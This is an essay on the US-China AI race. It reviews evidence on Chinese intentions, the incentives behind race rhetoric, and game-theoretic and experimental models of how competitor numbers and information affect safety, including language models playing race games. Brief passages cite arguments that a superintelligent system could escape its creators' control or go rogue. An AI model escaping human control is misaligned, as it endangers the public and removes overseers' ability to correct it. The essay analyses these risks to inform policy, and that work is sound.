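This reply is only partly convincing, because AI developers need the chips that those machines make, and America's large lead in computing capacity doesn't spread to other countries. But Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite this, which supports Arbel and Tokson more than their opponents.

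Self-improving AI is a harder case. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, a country seven months behind would lack progress that used to take almost six years. It might catch up just as fast once its own AI began to improve itself, but a leader could do a lot in those seven months.

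Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity, and diminishing returns to research, to prevent this. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and their historical examples don't settle it because none involved AI doing most of the research. Their argument works well against the idea that a country can win a permanent lead in ordinary AI products, but it is much weaker against the possibility of a short, decisive lead.

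### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They said its leaders mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could move beyond cheap exports. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

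Transformer updates the evidence to spring 2026. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Chinese funding is smaller too. The Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

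These two accounts aren't independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. However, others have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers competing on other things, which Brookings researcher Kyle Chan lists as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. In July, Axios declared that America's lead was gone, but in September it published *Inside China's mind on AI*, in which VandeHei (2026) reported that Chinese officials were concentrating on widespread use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

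Chinese companies look more like they are racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, Chow (2026) described Chinese developers trying to catch up on self-improving AI after Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to it. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026) that follows the Chinese debate, reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Its author had the impression that the companies now believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

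Some Chinese commentators also sound like their American counterparts. In *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, Zhou (2026) reported an academic's warning that China would lose power, perhaps even over Taiwan, unless it overhauled how it innovates.

The newest official evidence is harder to interpret. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about such risks in such an authoritative Chinese publication. *Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown. Four days later President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though China's own record of their meeting added little detail. A party that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has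 reason to cooperate, but also to want to reach one first. Aschenbrenner had predicted that Beijing would one day "wake up to AGI".

On balance, evidence from 2026 suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, but that several Chinese companies have begun trying to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are therefore right about the government but somewhat out of date about the companies.

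China's apparent restraint is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what China says and does in public, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside. The restraint may also be partly due to a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with plenty of factories and data but fewer advanced chips and less money to risk. The Chinese government might become interested in AGI if Huawei could make enough good chips.

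### Who benefits from the story

The computer scientists who warned about Japan stood to receive the funding their warnings attracted, and AI companies are in the same position now. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, collected cases in which the companies or their allies used China as an argument against regulation that had little to do with AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that new competition laws would help China. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations that had links to the technology industry or received money from it. China was fining its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, at about the same time, which weakened the officials' argument.

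Transformer gives examples from AI itself. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the opponents' website.

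Evidence about companies' motives is a good reason to check what they say about China against evidence about China from other sources, as officials should have done in 2017. It doesn't show that the companies are wrong, because a company can profit from a true claim.

Describing AI development as a race doesn't benefit the whole industry. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute called the race story a "double-edged sword" because export controls had cut chipmakers such as Nvidia off from a huge market. Nvidia and Anthropic take opposite sides on those controls, though both say they want America to win. Governments don't always accept the race argument either. In 2021 the Biden administration said the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American ones.

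### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of telling people there is one. Either could raise the risk of conflict or lead developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the language partly reflected real changes, such as China's published ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers.

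By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh's view had hardened. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argued that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same case: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that American behaviour would eventually lead China to join the race.

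International relations scholars call this mechanism a security dilemma. One state hurries out of fear, its rival sees the hurry as a threat and hurries too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how decision-makers might experience it. In an extract in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, American decision-makers worry about AI that can run propaganda campaigns or go rogue, but carry on because "in their eyes" they would otherwise "catastrophically lose to China". *Against racing to AGI* points out that the scenario predicts this race but doesn't recommend it.

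There is some evidence of this. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which began by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which each new American control pushes China to look for leverage over the United States.

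This evidence doesn't show how much the words matter by themselves. Rhodium's snowball consists mostly of export controls, and Chinese planners who can't buy Nvidia's best chips would see a rivalry even without American speeches about one. In 2017, before most of the American rhetoric, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI. If the two governments would be rivals anyway, American politicians could stop using the word "race" and change little. The conversation about joint guardrails in November 2026 also suggests that nine years of race talk have not made cooperation impossible.

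Race language probably does more harm within countries than between them. It gives people who want to skip a safety test an argument that is hard to answer in a meeting, and the anecdote from Shanghai suggests this happens in China as well.

### Where the other countries appear

The White House plan says that "the United States and its allies" must win, and Aschenbrenner wrote of the free world, but in both accounts Americans do the competing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave allies a slightly larger role in a 2024 essay. He proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly together and keep the important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then have a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would face a stronger army if they didn't. Sacks treats other countries mostly as customers.

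Journalists also paid little attention to foreign governments, which made up 1.4% of the organisations named in the articles about competition that Imbrie and colleagues found. The American government made up 16.7% and AI companies 35.9%. The articles all came from American sources, so some of the gap is unsurprising. Other countries feature more in CSET's earlier study, which included Reuters. In that study, Japanese companies were among those most often associated with talk of competition, and the French and Russian governments were the foreign institutions that most often used such talk to call for action.

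Other countries also adopt race language. The AI Now Institute describes a spread of "AI nationalisms" as more governments pursue sovereign AI, a term that Nvidia coined. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it earns money from each new entrant whether or not that country catches up.

Describing AI development as a race between the United States and China leaves out the countries that supply chip factories. An American president who wants to keep advanced chips away from China needs help from Japan and the other suppliers, so the Japanese government has some influence over a race it is not competing in.

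## How the number of competing projects changes the incentive to be safe

If Japan started a frontier project, it would join the United States and China as a third national competitor. Each extra competitor is another that might win while the others are still testing. Several researchers have studied this with mathematical models and mostly find that more competitors mean more danger, but the effect depends heavily on how strong the newcomer is and how it behaves.

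### A model with any number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that researchers still use. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

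The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the difference in capability between them.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0.4, for example, a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which depends on what the teams know about one another.

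Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth the difference, *se*, and the total gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

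*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1.

A team gains the same benefit from carelessness however many teams compete, but the downside shrinks as teams are added, because each team is less likely to win and its own carelessness is therefore less likely to matter. Doubling the number of teams is exactly as harmful as doubling the enmity, because the two appear in the formula only as the product *en*.

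Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams need to take more risks than strong ones, so we can look for an equilibrium where safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kc*. The most capable team then always wins, so a team with capability *c* wins with probability (*c*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are weaker. Lowering its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals that are slightly stronger, which adds ε(*n* − 1)*c*ⁿ⁻²/((1 − *k*)μⁿ⁻¹) to its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth *kce*. The lower safety also reduces its expected payoff by ε(*c*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1).

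Finally, suppose every team knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best, and let *s* be the leader's safety. To win, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team won't try to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*, and still win.

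Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the probability of a disaster.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk for low μ | Disaster risk for higher μ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if μ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

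### What happens when a third team joins two

Suppose enmity is 0.5, μ is 1, and two teams compete without knowing any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.5, so the team gains 0.005. It wins half the time, so it also loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster and has no reason to lower its safety. When a third team joins, each team wins only a third of the time, and the loss falls to 0.0033, which is less than the gain. All three teams then lower their safety to two-thirds, and the risk of a disaster rises from zero to 33%.

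The formulas give these results for all three cases, and for a race in which capability matters more:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 63% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 10% | 14% |

The jump from 0% to 33% is so large partly because two teams with these numbers are right at the edge of the safe region. At μ = 1.5, adding a third team with the same lack of information would change nothing.

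Lower enmity can cancel out the effect of a third team. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing the race less bad. If all three teams pledge half the prize to good causes, and each regards money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 under their formula. At μ = 1 with no information, this is low enough for all three teams to choose complete safety again.

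In one part of the table, the third team makes the race safer. At μ = 5, when each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% to 1.6%. In a two-team race, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. With three teams the cutoff rises to 2, so each team is more willing to take risks. But the most capable team wins, so there is no danger unless every team is below the cutoff. The probability of that is 0.3², or 9%, for two teams, and 0.4³, or 6.4%, for three. The best of three weak teams is also likely to be nearer the cutoff, and therefore more careful, than the best of two. With enmity at 0.5, a third team starts to reduce the risk when μ is above about 2.7.

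This exception probably matters little in today's race. Developers publish test results, and organisations such as Epoch AI and CAISI estimate the gap between countries, so competitors know quite a lot about one another, even if they can't test the models that rivals keep private. In the case where everyone's capability is public, adding a team always increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and recommended encouraging groups to merge.

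### A third team that starts far behind

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so a third team is as likely as either of the other two to be the most capable. But a Japanese frontier project would start far behind the American and Chinese developers.

The model implies that a distant third competitor adds no risk if everyone knows how far behind it is. The leader's safety depends only on the gap to the second team. A third team would have to be more careless than the second to win, so if the second team has no reason to try, neither does the third. This is an inference from the equations, and Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss the case. In their results, a third team raises the average risk because it is often one of the top two, though in one race out of three it comes last and changes nothing.

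The newcomer matters more if its rivals overestimate it. With no information, the risk rises because each team believes it has two equal rivals. A government could create that belief by announcing an ambitious programme, whether or not the programme was any good. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar effect in the 1980s.

Each team in the model chooses only once, so the model can't represent a country that starts far behind and gradually catches up. Some models built specifically to represent states focus more on the gap between leading and trailing states than on the number of competitors.

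### When any project can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a losing team is harmless however careless it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to gain. The companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower leaves more time for safety research.

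| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages are useful for comparing the rows, not for estimating the real danger. Gan took the 75% for three companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, and then adjusted the model so that three racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. Even the comparison depends on the starting figures. The risk stops rising after four companies only because the model reserves 5% of compute for safety, which caps capability research at 95%.

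Companies in a larger group race harder because each has more rivals to take customers from and is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. The second reason depends on the assumption that, at a given speed, five companies together are no more dangerous than two. When Gan instead gave each company a fixed amount of danger of its own, the pressure to hurry peaked at three companies, but the total risk still rose with every company up to the fifth because more of them were doing dangerous research.

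A distant newcomer seems more dangerous in this model than in Armstrong and colleagues'. By Gan's formula, a company two years behind two equal rivals would win only about 8% of the time, so it would put less pressure on them than an equal third company would, but its own research would still be dangerous. Whether a Japanese project far behind the leaders would add risk therefore depends largely on whether a country in third place could still cause a global catastrophe. It probably could, unless the leader had by then found a way to prevent accidents in other countries.

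*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model each new company brings its own compute. It finds that when more firms share the pool, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. It also finds that above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

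These economists also say that a new government project could make the race safer if it put safety ahead of speed, because it could encourage private developers to be more careful. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing a similar idea, and Japan could in principle do the same. The argument relies on developers slowing down when a competitor does. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they do so when a firm convincingly commits to going slower.

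Gan is less optimistic. In that model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each company would have anyway. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times what each company would have anyway, and with four, more than eight times. Below that level, the rivals speed up. A larger slowdown by one of three companies does make the others slow down, but only part of the way. So a careful newcomer could help, but it would have a harder time setting an example in a crowded race, and rivals would probably pay little attention to a project they didn't expect to win.

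### A race over many rounds

Real developers make decisions about safety repeatedly, and can react to one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race with many rounds, in each of which a team develops AI safely or unsafely. A safe team pays a cost and moves forward one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves *v* steps, where *v* is more than 1. Teams earn a small amount each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that has been unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability of *p* times the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing for that round.

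Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, two comparisons explain most of the results. If both teams are safe, they share the prize, and if both are unsafe, they still share it and reach it *v* times as quickly, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Being safe is therefore better for the group when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

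Safe behaviour spreads only if it also benefits the individual team. If a team is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival, a safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much on average, and the unsafe team gets it *v* times as fast. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

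If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues divide races into three zones accordingly:

- When the risk of a setback is above 78%, teams learn to be safe by themselves, so regulation makes no difference.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Below 33%, the teams do better by taking the risk, and rules that force them to be safe leave them worse off.

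Adding competitors makes the middle zone larger. With *N* teams in a race, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*v*), where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. It rises from 78% for two teams to 88% for three, 92% for four and 94% for five, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then takes the prize from all the safe ones. A third competitor therefore strengthens the case for regulation, even when everyone agrees that safety would be better for the group.

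By contrast, when the prize is far off and teams care more about their regular earnings, most teams behave safely, and in the middle zone they are more cautious than is good for the group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in this situation should encourage risk-taking, for example by inspecting less.

This advice is hard to apply to a disaster that could affect the whole world. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average earnings, and in their basic model a setback hurts only the team that was unsafe. They also tried a version where a setback hurts the other teams, but in neither version does anyone outside the race lose anything. If the public were also at risk, regulation would start to help at a level of danger below 33%. They also assume that players learn by watching many races and copying the winners, but two or three governments racing to build AI may get only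 one attempt.

Who competes with whom may matter as much as the number of competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on networks, so that players compete only with those they are connected to. The results hardly changed when every player had the same number of connections, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. AI development looks uneven in this way, which would make the conduct of the biggest American and Chinese developers more important than the addition of another project with few connections.

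### People and language models in race games

Everything so far depends on assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these assumptions by having people recruited online play a race in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player one step and earned 0.6 or 1 unit, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned 2 or 2.4 units. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

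Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. The players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The more interesting results came from searching the data afterwards, so they are less certain. The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's last move. When two players were level, the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. People who played unsafe in the first round also tended to play unsafe later.

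The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of extra lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. The rules also gave losing players a reason to be reckless. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the higher earnings from unsafe choices at no risk. A country that falls behind in a real AI race could still have an accident.

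In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared them with the human players. These are the shares of unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

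GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but didn't play like the humans. Individual people varied widely, while most models repeated a few patterns. People and Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mainly to their rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. In each race, every player was a copy of the same model.

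| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose steadily as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices 54% of the time against one opponent and 84% against two, but the number of players may not be the cause. The larger games also used different payoffs and longer instructions, and Pham and colleagues didn't run a matching two-player version.

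It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models may do better, but the main quiz didn't cover them. Changing the description of a company's boss from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a much bigger effect than any change in the number of players produced.

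These experiments are weak evidence about states. Their players couldn't negotiate, inspect each other or sign an agreement, and a setback hurt only the player who had it. Han worked on both experiments, as well as the original race game and the network study, so all four share many assumptions. The finding most likely to apply to states is that people responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, since governments also tend to copy their rivals. The human experiment always had two players, so the only evidence about three or more competitors comes from two small language models playing against copies of themselves.

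## How the gap between rivals, and what they know of it, changes the risk

A wider American lead over China could make AI development safer by giving the United States time to be careful, or riskier, because a country that is behind may take bigger risks to catch up. Several researchers have modelled races between states to find out when each effect is stronger.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that compete to be first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may move up a level by chance. At level 3 it can deploy the technology without danger and win. At level 2 it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. At level 1 it has only a crude, risky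 version. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

The numbers behind one of their charts show why a laggard might not wait. If a state at level 1 deploys, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster in that period. Suppose it also has a 3% chance of winning, which leaves an 86% chance that nothing happens. If the laggard is sure to lose by waiting and enmity is 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and one attempt is worth −0.11 − 0.86 × 0.9, or about −0.88, so it deploys even though a disaster is almost four times as likely as a win. If enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and an attempt is worth −0.54, so it waits.

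If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy a version that is just as likely to end the race, but with a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning. A very hostile laggard becomes much less dangerous when it catches up, because it no longer has to rely on technology it barely understands.

With less hostile rivals, the opposite happens. If two states are level and both wait, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of −*e*/2. With the same numbers, a cautious attempt is better than waiting when *e* is above about 0.14, but a laggard gambles only when *e* is above roughly 0.8. Between those values, the laggard stays out while it is behind and joins in once it has caught up. A laggard also gives up, however hostile it is, if its technology is too poor to give it a real chance of winning.

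Chinese developers are close enough to be capable laggards in this sense, so the most important factor is how bad the Chinese government thinks an American victory would be. It doesn't seem interested in racing to superintelligence, which suggests that it isn't desperate yet. In the model, more enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

However, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the AI has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold off while the gap lasts. If researchers cut that risk to below 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the total danger rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it. A small safety advance may therefore be worse than none if it persuades governments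 to use AI they had been afraid to use.

Stafford and colleagues also modelled a race between three states. One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good. For values in between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. This is roughly the situation that would arise if Japan entered the race well behind the United States and China.

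Stafford and colleagues advise against a general policy of other countries helping the laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, because reducing hostility may work better. Helping a laggard that is hopelessly behind could also backfire badly by making it just capable enough to gamble.

### What happens when rivals learn each other's strength

The many-team model in which the most capable team can afford to be careful assumes that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-state version. As before, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning now depends on its lead in performance and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

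chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5 and 99% if *m* is 50. A higher *m* makes the race more decisive, so a state can gain more by skipping a precaution.

If the two states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners on safety, and the leader has less pressure to do so. If they find that they are nearly level, each has a strong reason to cut corners, since a small advantage could decide the race.

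In most races the calming effect is stronger, so openness is safer than secrecy, but openness is more dangerous in very decisive races, where a little extra speed almost guarantees victory. In those races, two states that know they are close will give up nearly all their precautions. If luck matters more, they gain much less from each precaution they drop, and they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability react less to this change, because much of the danger among them comes from weak states that take risks in case their rival is weak too.

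The exception is more plausible than it sounds. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. Openness becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* passes 6. At *m* = 6, a capability lead of 0.1 wins only about 65% of the time.

Two historical cases illustrate how what rivals know about each other's progress can affect a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rushing its own missile programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, which helped it avoid a race with its rivals.

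The missile case supports only half of the argument. It shows that a false belief about a rival can start a build-up, but the United States kept building after it learned that it was well ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of these missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent far more money to speed it up. If AI developers have become similarly confident that more compute and better training will produce superintelligence, their race has become more decisive, and proof that China is only months behind could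 do more harm than good. States act on what they believe about decisiveness, so exaggerated claims that success is near and certain could have the same effect.

### Would states prefer to hold back?

These models assume a race and work out how careful the competitors will be. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead ask whether states should want to race at all. They accept two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

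- **War.** If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have a reason to attack the data centres before the system was ready.
- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat any army would also be a threat to its own country if it escaped control.
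- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so an American victory might end American democracy.

They consider how the United States might avoid a war. China might not realise what was happening, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The Americans might keep their project secret, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. China might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Without better security, Chinese spies could steal the American model and erase the lead, but better security would give China more reason to attack.

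Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even rather poor inspections would give it enough confidence to do so.

The inference from shared danger to a preference for restraint is weak, because mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma too. The situation is a trust dilemma only if a state that is certain its rival will hold back would rather do the same than race alone.

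Whether this is true depends on what the state wants. Suppose racing alone brings a 90% chance of safe dominance and a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state that trusts its rival completely will still race if, compared with today, it considers catastrophe less than nine times as bad as dominance is good. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states only want to be safe, so dominance over a restrained rival has no extra value. The US government's stated goal of global dominance in technology is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

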